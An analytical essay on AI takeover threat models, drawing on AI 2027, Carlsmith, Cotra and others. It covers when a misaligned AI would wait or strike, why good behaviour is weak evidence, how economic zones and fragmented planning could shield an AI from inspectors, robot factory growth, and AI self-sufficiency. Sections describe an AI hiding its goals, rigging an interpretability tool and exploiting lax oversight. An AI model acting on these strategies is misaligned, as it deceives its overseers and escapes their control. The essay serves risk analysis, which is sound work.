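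Even then, the AI would seize power only if that looked better than the alternatives. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present job (which Carlsmith calls satisfaction), how much she wants the money (ambition), how much she objects to lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion).

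Adding two of them to the illustration changes the result. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth −1, and being replaced before it tries is worth 0. If d is 0.4, acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while waiting is worth 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48. An AI that dislikes failure this much would rather wait, even though waiting lowers its chance of taking power. If it valued continued ordinary service at 0.5, it would prefer that service to either plan.

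But suppose people later give the same AI so much control over the economy and the armed forces that an attempt would succeed 99 percent of the time. Trying is then worth 0.98, and the AI rebels although its goals haven't changed. Carlsmith argues more generally that when takeover is very easy, fear of failure hardly matters, and an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Even a mild preference for power might then be enough to make it try. So an AI could serve people for years with no plan to betray them, and turn on them only once integration had made takeover easy.

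### Good behaviour as evidence

Both an aligned AI and a misaligned AI that is waiting would usually behave well, so good behaviour does little to tell them apart. Suppose overseers think there is a 10 percent chance that their AI is misaligned and waiting. They also think an aligned AI has a 99 percent chance of going a year without incident, and a waiting one has a 95 percent chance. After such a year, the probability that the AI is misaligned falls only to about 9.6 percent. A year without incident does help rule out impatient or careless systems, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

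An AI's good behaviour would be more informative if the AI believed it could safely take power. Testers can stage such an opportunity, but a very capable AI might recognise the test, and offering it a real opportunity would be reckless.

Overseers can also look for evidence of what the AI is thinking. Its written reasoning is useful, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that such reasoning can mislead because it doesn't always reflect a model's actual motivations. Tools that read a model's internal activity might be more reliable, though in AI 2027 Agent-5 wins trust with a rigged one. Such a tool would be more convincing if it had found hidden goals that researchers had planted in other models, and if the AI under examination had not helped build it.

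Independent checks would also help. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR and three other outside organisations will test its models' alignment and its monitoring systems on site. OpenAI also says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. It would like these documents to become safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence used in other safety-critical industries, but admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

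People can also limit what an AI could do if its goals turned out to be bad. Carlsmith calls this option control. One example is OpenAI's central system for halting research jobs, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works because a research job, unlike a power grid, can stop without hurting anyone.

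## Special economic zones and human workers directed by AI

Unlike halting a research job, halting an industrial region would put many people out of work and might leave others short of goods. The special economic zones in AI 2027 are industrial regions. Like them, real zones waive ordinary rules, usually to attract investment, and most have a physical boundary and their own infrastructure, according to *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019). Companies inside often pay less tax, import machinery duty-free and get their permits from a single office. Some zones are also exempt from national labour rules.

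### How often zones succeed

The best-known success is Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. It was one of four zones that China set up in 1980, according to Palladium. China later created many more, and by 2010 its zones accounted for over 30 million jobs, 22 percent of the country's GDP and 60 percent of its exports, according to the International Growth Centre's *Doing Special Economic Zones right* (2019). Other governments copied the idea, and the number of zones worldwide rose from 176 in 1986 to about 3,500 in 2006.

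Most zones have done much worse than Shenzhen. Frick and colleagues studied 346 of them in 22 countries, nearly all developing ones, from 2007 to 2012. Few zones publish reliable figures, so the researchers estimated growth from how much brighter each zone became in satellite images taken at night. The average zone grew at about the same pace as its country. Only 65 grew clearly faster, and about one in four grew much more slowly. Zones did better if they were large, close to a big city or in a country that already had industry. Tax breaks and other incentives had no consistent link with growth.

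Night lights are an imperfect measure, since a factory can switch to more valuable products without using more light. Zones may also bring benefits that growth comparisons miss. VoxDev's *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa* (2025) reports substantial gains in wealth, utilities and education among households living near African zones. Still, waiving rules rarely seems to be enough to make a place grow fast. None of the 346 zones had trillions of dollars to spend or a superhuman planner, so the zones in AI 2027 could be exceptions. If so, most of their growth would come from the money and the planner rather than from the waived rules.

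### What a zone would give an AI

Some rules slow construction without giving outsiders much information about the site. For example, if a government moves a factory to the front of the queue for electricity connections, the factory opens sooner and inspectors keep their access. By contrast, an exemption from labour or safety inspections means that inspectors no longer walk around the site and talk to the workers. Skipping these visits might save only a few days, but an AI with something to hide would probably value the exemption more than the faster connection.

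South Korea's plans give a rough idea of how much time a government can save. Kim (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, reports that the government wants to set up semiconductor industrial parks in five years or less, instead of more than ten, by handling permits, compensation and design at the same time. The zones in AI 2027 are much faster, making a million robots a month within about half a year. Faster paperwork alone could not achieve that, though converting car factories and the AI's skill at managing construction would help.

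Having one planner for many firms speeds up building and weakens oversight. Normally, a company that wants ten thousand motors has to convince a supplier, and perhaps a bank, both of which ask questions because they could lose money. An AI that plans for all these firms can schedule the order itself. Each firm sees just its own part of the plan, so only the AI can see how the parts fit together. If the AI also directed the zone's capital and labour, it could move machines and workers from consumer goods to weapons without negotiating with anybody.

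Zones can also keep outsiders away. In the AI 2027 scenario, China builds a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026, with a huge data centre and secure housing and offices for AI researchers. The security is meant to protect secrets from foreign spies, but it would also make it harder for journalists and independent safety researchers to find out whether the AI was behaving strangely.

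A government can speed up AI projects and still keep oversight of them. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes that the US government speed up permits and power supplies for very large AI data centres and require strong security from the companies in return. These security measures would mainly stop other countries from stealing AI models and would do little to protect against a misaligned model. But a government could use the same bargain to demand access for inspectors.

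### Zones proposed or created in 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have given an AI authority to plan a special economic zone. The schemes announced so far leave decisions with ministers, committees and investors, and many are still mostly plans.

In the United States, President Trump promised to charter ten "freedom cities", privately developed towns on federal land. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that libertarian groups wanted him to name the first sites on 4 July, but PolitiFact's *Create deregulated "freedom cities" on federal land* rates the promise as stalled. Bloomberg Government's *'Freedom Cities' Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* says supporters want to experiment without the limits of environmental and labour laws. Some of the plans involve AI. The startup Frontier Valley wants 512 acres of a former naval air station in Alameda, California,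 for AI, robotics and advanced manufacturing, according to The Nerd Reich's *Startup seeks Trump AI emergency for California tech city*. Gizmodo reports that the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank wants to build industrial parks on federal land to boost AI.

Washington is also planning a zone abroad. In April 2026 it announced a 4,000-acre industrial hub in the Philippines, which the State Department described as "AI-native", according to the Manila Bulletin (2026). At about 1,600 hectares, the hub would be larger than any zone in the study by Frick and colleagues. Beltran's *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* says it would reportedly operate under American common law. The State Department called the hub a platform for allied manufacturing, so "AI-native" seems to refer to the industry it would serve, not to who would run it. The two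 governments had not signed an agreement by late November, according to Smith (2026) in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*.

Britain has gone further, though its AI Growth Zones are for data centres, not factories. The UK Government gives them priority for grid connections. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the measures also include help with electricity prices in some locations, faster planning approval in England, and permission for developers to build their own high-voltage infrastructure. These measures mostly speed up development. Local councils still consider planning applications, and the law firm CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* describes a proposed national team of experts to advise them. The government designated a zone in Lanarkshire in January 2026, but Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* finds delivery uneven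 and says the programme's headline figures are mainly commitments and forecasts.

South Korea's plan comes closest to the waived red tape in the story. Kim reports that a bill before parliament contains about 320 exemptions from which local governments and companies could choose. They could also ask the government to temporarily suspend other rules. Two committees would review each zone, the prime minister would approve it and the industry minister would designate it. A company could presumably still have an AI write its application and choose the exemptions. That would give the AI some influence over the zone without any formal authority, especially if the committees had trouble understanding the plan.

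Chinese provinces are investing in companies whose AI learns from workers on factory floors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but this supports an industry rather than creating a zone with its own rules. Oman issued regulations for its special economic zones and free zones in September 2026. Times of Oman's *Executive Regulations issued for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones Law* (2026) describes the regulations as a general effort to attract investment and make the zones more competitive.

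### AI-directed human labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI planners to rely on people for physical work at first. In what they call AI-directed human labour, workers carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches and advises each of them in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories work, and adjust a complicated project as people fall behind or finish early. Davidson and Hadshar think this will probably come before fully autonomous robot factories because it requires only smarter AI, not better machines.

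They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. The table compares their figures with more cautious ones, which are based on the low ends of their ranges for workers and firms and adjusted for a shortage of machinery when more people take up manual work.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Their reasoning | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average | 1.5× |
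| Better-run firms | 3× | Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations multiplies it by 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.7× |
| More manual workers | 2× | People whose mental work AI has taken over switch to manual work | 1.6× |
| Combined | About 10× | The factors multiply to 12, which they round down | About 4× |

The range for workers describes people three standard deviations above the average, or about one worker in 740 if productivity follows a normal distribution. An average worker could reach that level by following instructions only if the best workers' advantage came mostly from knowing what to do. Some of it surely comes from strength, dexterity or effort, which instructions can't supply. Based on the studies Davidson and Hadshar cite, moving the average worker up by one standard deviation would raise output by only about 20 to 30 percent. But they point out that AI might find better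 methods than any worker uses today.

The estimate for firms stops at two standard deviations because AI without advanced robots could do little to improve a firm's equipment quickly. Even so, multiplying the first two factors probably counts some gains twice. A firm may be unusually productive partly because it employs unusually good workers, and the first factor already includes that gain.

A rich country with many office workers may be able to double its number of manual workers, but a country where most people already work with their hands could not. The new workers would also need tools. In a standard textbook model, if the stock of machinery stays the same, output rises with the number of workers to the power of about two-thirds, so doubling the workers multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

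None of these figures comes from a trial in which an AI directed manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimates of the gains from workers and firms on existing differences, and offer the last factor as a guess. A useful trial would compare similar crews doing the same job with and without AI instructions, and run long enough to show whether people began to ignore the instructions or quit. Until such trials cover many kinds of work, the fourfold and tenfold figures are both guesses. Either would be a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

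### Building without robots

An AI with willing or deceived workers does not need robots to begin building, even if it makes those workers no more productive than they are now. Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to AI takeover involve an AI controlling new physical infrastructure. People already build factories and data centres for whoever pays them, and few would need to share the AI's aims. A worker told to install a pump may be unable to tell what the building is for. In some stories, an AI directs laboratory staff through earpieces in much the same way.

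The workers could also help to train the robots that replace them. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to lag behind AI that works only on computers, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Millions of people wearing cameras while they follow instructions would supply a lot of that data.

Until the robots arrive, however, the AI has to keep its workers alive and cooperative. They can strike, leave or tell outsiders what they have seen. If a zone employs 10,000 people, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance per year of noticing something wrong and telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 63 percent. The outsider would also have to act on the warning, which doesn't always happen. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. High pay and company shares would discourage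 workers from leaving or complaining, and the workers in AI 2027 receive both.

Organised workers can affect a zone before it exists. When South Korea's government presented its plan for special zones in October 2026, the two main union federations demanded that it withdraw exemptions from rules on working hours and fixed-term contracts (Kwon 2026, *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"*). The ruling party had already introduced two versions of the bill, one with the working-hours exemption and one without.

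A zone is also easy to find. Frick and colleagues tracked hundreds of them from satellite images, and a foreign government could do the same to a zone growing suspiciously fast, although the images wouldn't reveal what all its factories were making. Because the zone can't move, the host government could cut its power or block its roads. Local people can object too. Smith describes protests in several Philippine cities against the proposed American hub, and at least 245 arrests around the protests during Trump's visit in November. Opponents want the government to publish the draft agreement, and *‘Make Pax Silica deal public’* (Rosete, 2026) reports demands that it disclose the terms on legal jurisdiction, regulatory exemptions and security. The hub would stand in an area with a long American military history, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept American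 bases in the country.

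## Robot factories and how fast they could multiply

Directing human workers raises output only once, but machines that build more machines can keep multiplying until they run short of materials, energy or space. Davidson and Hadshar describe a full industrial explosion as one that involves no human labour at any stage. They picture a large set of factories, some making parts for the machines in others, that can together produce everything in the set, so no single robot has to copy itself. The speed of this growth affects how long a misaligned AI would need human workers.

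Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to start later than the one in which AI speeds up AI research, because data on physical work is scarce and physical tasks are more varied than research tasks. Companies are building special equipment to collect the missing data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 480*, describes a thin glove from Meta that records fingertip force and hand position while the wearer handles objects.

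They also expect the loop to run more slowly. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, whereas a comparable doubling in robot technology perhaps takes one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy than AI models. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it has trained it, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots even if it had a perfect design. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

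### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast self-replicating robots could double in number. Both assume today's machines and plentiful AI to run them.

One estimate asks how long factories take to produce their own value. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year could pay for a second factory in a year, and one that makes half as much would need two years. The doubling time is therefore the value of the capital divided by the value added each year. (A summary table in their note has this fraction upside down, but the worked examples are right.) For American manufacturing in 2022 they give capital of 5.4 and value added of 2.6, so

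5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The note gives both figures in billions of dollars, but the correct unit must be trillions, since manufacturing is about a tenth of a roughly $26 trillion economy. The error doesn't change the ratio between them.

They then adjust this estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. The division also ignores the cost of human labour, but they think running factories day and night would outweigh that cost. Finally, they suppose superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to between six months and a year.

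The division also leaves out compounding. If new machines start work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 48 percent a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.48, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. A bigger problem is that growth this fast requires putting all output into new capital, leaving nothing for consumers. Mines and power stations would have to grow as well, and they generally need more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

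Their other estimate, to which they give less weight, asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that could do any manual job might work three times the hours and, under AI direction, be twice as productive, so it would do $240,000 of work. Humanoids cost somewhere between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. At $100,000, the robot repays its cost in

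100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

That is too fast, as Davidson and Hadshar say. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because a manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the factory cost now spread over ten years of robots has to be recovered from one year's robots. In the extreme case where the whole price of a robot is factory cost, a doubling time of T years means that each robot costs $100,000 × 10/T and earns $240,000 × T in that time. The two are equal when T is about two years. If factory cost is only half the price, T is about a year and a half.

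Davidson and Hadshar estimate a similar doubling time of one to two years. They add that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, rather than the year or two it takes now. They then assume that half of a robot's cost pays for human mental work that AI could do instead, so they halve their estimate to about a year or less.

The $40,000 wage is the weakest assumption here. It is what manual labour earns while labour is scarce, but if a hundred million robots shared the same tools and building sites, each robot's work would be worth less. The result also depends heavily on how productive the robot is. A robot that works a single shift at half a person's speed does $20,000 of work a year and takes five years to repay its cost.

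The main text of their note gives a doubling time of around a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The longer figure fits their historical examples better, because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### Learning curves

If robot technology stayed the same, so would the growth rate. But manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. If the cost of making a robot halves, the existing robots and factories can make twice as many in a year, so the growth rate doubles.

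Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production must double before cost halves. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemical industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a famous exception. The only figure they found for robots was one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. They settle on a range of one to five.

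Suppose the doubling time starts at one year, and cost halves every three doublings, which halves the doubling time too. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and so on. These periods add up to no more than six years, so on paper the number of robots becomes infinite by then. In practice, growth would hit some limit first. Davidson and Hadshar use animals for a sense of the fastest possible growth. Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit fly populations can double in days. They also warn that if one essential kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than the rest, it could limit overall growth.

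In AI 2027, only about two years pass between the opening of the zones and the death of humanity. At one doubling a year, that allows two doublings, so costs would not yet have halved if halving them takes three. Learning matters much more for what an AI could do in ten years than in two.

### Robots in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports three, from the research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint and from a Chinese industry alliance. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a fourth, from the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest, from a Chinese industry body called the Committee of 100. The table shows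 each count doubled to give a yearly rate, and how many more doublings it would take to reach 12 million a year, the equivalent of the million a month in AI 2027.

| Who counted | First half of 2026 | Yearly rate | Doublings to 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 38,000 | 8.3 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 44,000 | 8.1 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.9 |
| Chinese alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | 60,000 | 7.6 |
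| Committee of 100 (Chinese makers only) | over 40,000 | 80,000 | 7.2 |

The Committee of 100 didn't disclose how it counted, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). An earlier report put Chinese shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, or 85 percent of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). The new forecast fits the lower counts better than the highest one.

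All the counts show fast growth. IDC's figure is more than five times the previous year's, and Counterpoint's is about four times.

It is much less clear how much useful work these robots do. Tao and Zhang repeat the industry report's claim that humanoids have moved into routine use, but 廖 found exhibitors at the same conference who were still arranging trials with manufacturers. Teams of robots from UBTECH, a Chinese maker, have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts, but on trial production lines. Some of UBTECH's orders come from centres that use robots to collect training data, so those robots aren't replacing factory workers. In the United States, Tesla's Optimus is in early production, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026).

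According to its accounts, UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, or 760,000 yuan (a little over $100,000) per robot. This is close to the cost that Davidson and Hadshar use, although it is a selling price and includes services. The payback calculation depends on robots working around the clock with few repairs, and shipment figures don't measure reliability.

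Conventional industrial robots, the fixed arms that weld and paint, are far more common and have decades of proven use. Factories install roughly half a million a year. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to build robots, and some of its production runs unattended for long stretches. Its operation is probably the closest thing to a self-replicating factory, but people still maintain the plant and other companies supply many of the parts.

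### A million robots a month

Humanoid robot production doubled about twice in the past year. At that rate, it would reach a million a month around 2030 without any superintelligence, though few industries keep growing that fast once they are large. If this one did so until mid-2028, when the zones in AI 2027 open, it would then be making between 0.6 and 1.3 million robots a year. To reach a million a month about six months later, production would have to double another three or four times, or once every six to eight weeks.

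Robots that take a year to double in number can't grow that fast, so the AI has to take over existing factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this point in an appendix. They compare the process to American car factories switching to making planes and tanks in the Second World War, and assume that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster.

The wartime record gives them some support. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and nearly 48,000 in 1942, which is three doublings in two years. At five times the speed, three doublings would take just under five months, roughly the pace the story requires. The factor of five is a guess, though, and they say they are very uncertain about it. AI could greatly speed up design, scheduling and worker training, but it could do less to shorten the time concrete takes to set or a toolmaker takes to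 cut a new press die. Aircraft makers in 1940 also had working designs and staff who had built them before.

The firms that make motors and gearboxes would have to convert along with the car plants. A humanoid has dozens of joints, most of which need a motor and a gearbox, so a million robots a month would use tens of millions of these parts. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because investors in the story put in trillions of dollars and robots could get cheaper as production grew. At $100,000 each, 12 million robots a year would cost $1.2 trillion, nearly half the value added by all American manufacturing. If the cost halved with every three doublings of production, eight doublings would bring it down to about $16,000 a robot, or $190 billion a year.

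Kokotajlo and colleagues also point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 vehicles a year, weighing some 1.5 million tons. They compare the plant's floor area with that of the Empire State Building and conclude that the plant probably weighs well under a million tons. But most of a car's weight arrives at the plant as steel, batteries and finished parts, and comparing the plant's weight with its output leaves out the factories that made those. Family cars are also much easier to make, per ton, than precision machine tools. The estimate from capital and value added is better evidence, because value added excludes what a factory buys from others.

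The later part of the story requires more robots than conversion can supply. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, from doubling every 20 years to doubling every seven or eight months. If robot production started at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled at the faster rate, it would add about 46 million robots by mid-2030, compared with more than three billion human workers in the world. To build a billion in that time, production would have to double roughly every two months. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the number of robots might eventually double in weeks, but they give no reason to expect that so soon.

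An AI that wanted only to survive without people might not need so many. If each robot did the work of six people, as in the payback calculation, 46 million robots would match about 276 million workers, which is more than the American workforce. Whether they could make everything they needed depends on the range of industries they could run as well as their number.

### Kaveh's objection

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that people who write about extinction spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes misaligned and then two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is. Kaveh says these writers treat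 the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always finds a way to win.

The hardware maker geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, writes that a boat from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make, and that suppliers send the wrong part or the part fails after 20 minutes. These problems are manageable, but the delays usually aren't caused by how fast the people involved work. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, likewise urge people to think harder about what physical transformation would take.

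Kokotajlo and colleagues partly answer this in the appendix to their scenario, which they published before Kaveh wrote. The AI in their story at first uses human factories, mines and transport, and opens its own mines only when it outgrows the human ones. By contrast, engineers in a 2016 NASA study that Clark summarises planned a self-replicating industry on the Moon, starting with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment and machines about as simple as those of the 1700s. They expected it to go through six generations of machinery over a few decades, and to make all its own electronics only in the last. An AI on Earth could skip most of those steps for as long as it could trade with people.

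There is also a difference between a delay and a limit on output. A chip that takes three months to make doesn't stop a factory from finishing thousands every day. Delays slow growth only because new machines start work later. If the existing machines can produce a fraction a of their own value each year, and each new machine takes L years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

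The table gives the doubling times that follow, starting from the 48 percent a year for American manufacturing and ignoring wear.

| Output per unit of capital | No delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 17 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| Twice as high | 9 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Four times as high | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |

A three-month delay hardly matters at today's productivity, so slow shipping and chip production are a weak argument against robot factories doubling every year or two. They are a much stronger argument against doubling every few weeks, because waiting would then take up most of the time needed to expand. Kaveh's objection therefore works well against a scenario where an AI covers the prairies by 2030, but less well against one where it has a large industry by the late 2030s.

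Some economists would reject even the slower version. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect further huge gains in AI capabilities, but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Their forecast is for advanced economies as a whole, so a small robot sector could double every year for a while without contradicting it. A sector that began at 1 percent of the economy would add about one percentage point to growth in its first year and about eight in its fourth, which would be hard to reconcile with the forecast.

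Slow construction would also protect people in AI 2027 less than Kaveh's title suggests. Humans in that story lose control before the zones open, and they welcome the building work, so the AI need not hurry or hide it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years later. If the factories took until 2040, people would live ten years longer, but the delay would give them a chance to stop the AI only if they could still find out what it was doing and act against it.

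## Supply chains and whether an AI could outlast its human suppliers

In AI 2027, the AI spares people until its robots and factories can keep its computers running without human help. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She counts the AIs' physical equipment as part of this population, including chip factories, power plants and maintenance robots. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that they might at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by improving their software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations, and over longer periods find substitutes for scarce materials.

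An AI capable of running every power station would still fail this test if humans were running them, because it might not get robots there in time. The test also requires growth as well as survival, but an AI that only wanted to outlast humanity could stay the same size for centuries.

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post by AI Impacts, argues that an AI that killed all humans in something like today's society would destroy itself too. People run the electricity grid, AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. This dependence gives an AI with long-term goals a strong reason to wait, but it doesn't protect people from a careless one. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the post imagines an AI that wrecks civilisation, later needs maintenance, and finds nobody available to do it.

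Cotra adds that AIs might take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027.

### From quartz to a running server

An AI chip begins as quartz, which refiners turn into extremely pure silicon. (The purest quartz mostly goes into the crucibles that hold the molten silicon.) Manufacturers grow the silicon into large crystals and saw them into wafers, and a chip plant spends about three months building circuits on each wafer. The plant needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, according to *The Silicon Leash*. Other factories package the chips with memory and mount them in servers.

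The servers then need a building, cooling and electricity. Saville (2026) traces data-centre hardware back to CNC machines, the computer-controlled tools that cut metal parts, and warns that the supply of operators is running out.

| Stage | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Driverless trucks and trains carry ore at some large mines | Blast rock, repair vehicles, maintain refineries |
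| Wafers | Furnaces grow crystals under computer control | Replace crucibles and worn parts, investigate bad batches |
| Lithography machines | Precision tools cut and polish components | Assemble, align and service the machines |
| Chip plants | Overhead vehicles carry wafers from one machine to the next | Service equipment, trace faults, adjust settings |
| Ports and roads | Automated cranes and vehicles move containers at some terminals | Secure cargo, crew ships, drive most lorries |
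| Data centres | Software assigns work and detects failed parts | Swap parts, repair cooling and wiring |
| Power | Control systems balance supply and demand | Mend lines, overhaul turbines, deliver fuel |

Machines do much of the routine work at most of these stages, but people keep the machines running. The share of work done by machines is therefore a poor guide to how long a site could run unattended. A chip plant where machines perform 99 percent of the steps might still stop within days if nobody could fix the first serious fault.

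In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring automation by how much output would fall if the humans left. She says output in every major sector would still fall by 100 percent. Farm machinery, for example, would sit idle in the fields. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when machines can produce something on their own, however slowly. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans, and at supremacy, output would rise if the humans left. Self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to adequacy in AI production, which covers the whole chain from chips and factory equipment to power plants. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and thinks adequacy in AI production would follow once AI had spread to enough workplaces and had enough robots to operate.

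### Ten years or fifty

Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. She says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In January she had written that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

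Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no obvious breakthrough. He expects it will take another 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype that can do what a person does to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

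Lee and Cotra disagree about whether bodies or brains hold back today's humanoids. Lee emphasizes bodies, pointing out that the human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra leans towards brains, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. In support of Lee's view, companies rarely hire people to operate robots remotely. If the bodies were good enough, a human operator could already supply the brain, and many people would do it for low pay. But this evidence is inconclusive, because remote operators also have to cope with delays and usually can't feel what the robot is touching. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

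Lee's argument about repair is probably his better one. People heal from small injuries and can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless to most businesses. He agrees with Cotra that production costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off, but says reliability is much harder to forecast. Ten years ago, the self-driving cars that became Waymo's handled about 99 percent of situations, and nobody could tell how long the rest would take.

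However, an AI trying to survive doesn't need its robots to be profitable. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and another robot needs ten hours to fix it. Repairs then take up only about 6 percent of the fleet's time. That might ruin a business that could hire humans instead, but an AI with no humans left could tolerate it, provided that robots could do every repair and make the parts. Lee's point about cost is therefore mainly a reason to expect companies to deploy fewer robots before a takeover.

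Lee also thinks that businesses will go on pairing specialised machines with people. A fixed robot arm might do most of a job cheaply while a person brings it the parts, and buying a humanoid robot to carry them would waste money. Many of these leftover tasks are scattered, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings and dealing with surprises at a particular mine in Chile. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will probably take over such tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation from the same broad training.

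The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure how profitable automation would be, since replacing a plant's staff might save their wages without making the plant run much faster. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, respond that the main gain would be the ability to build more plants, because demand for AI chips is outpacing supply and trained staff are scarce.

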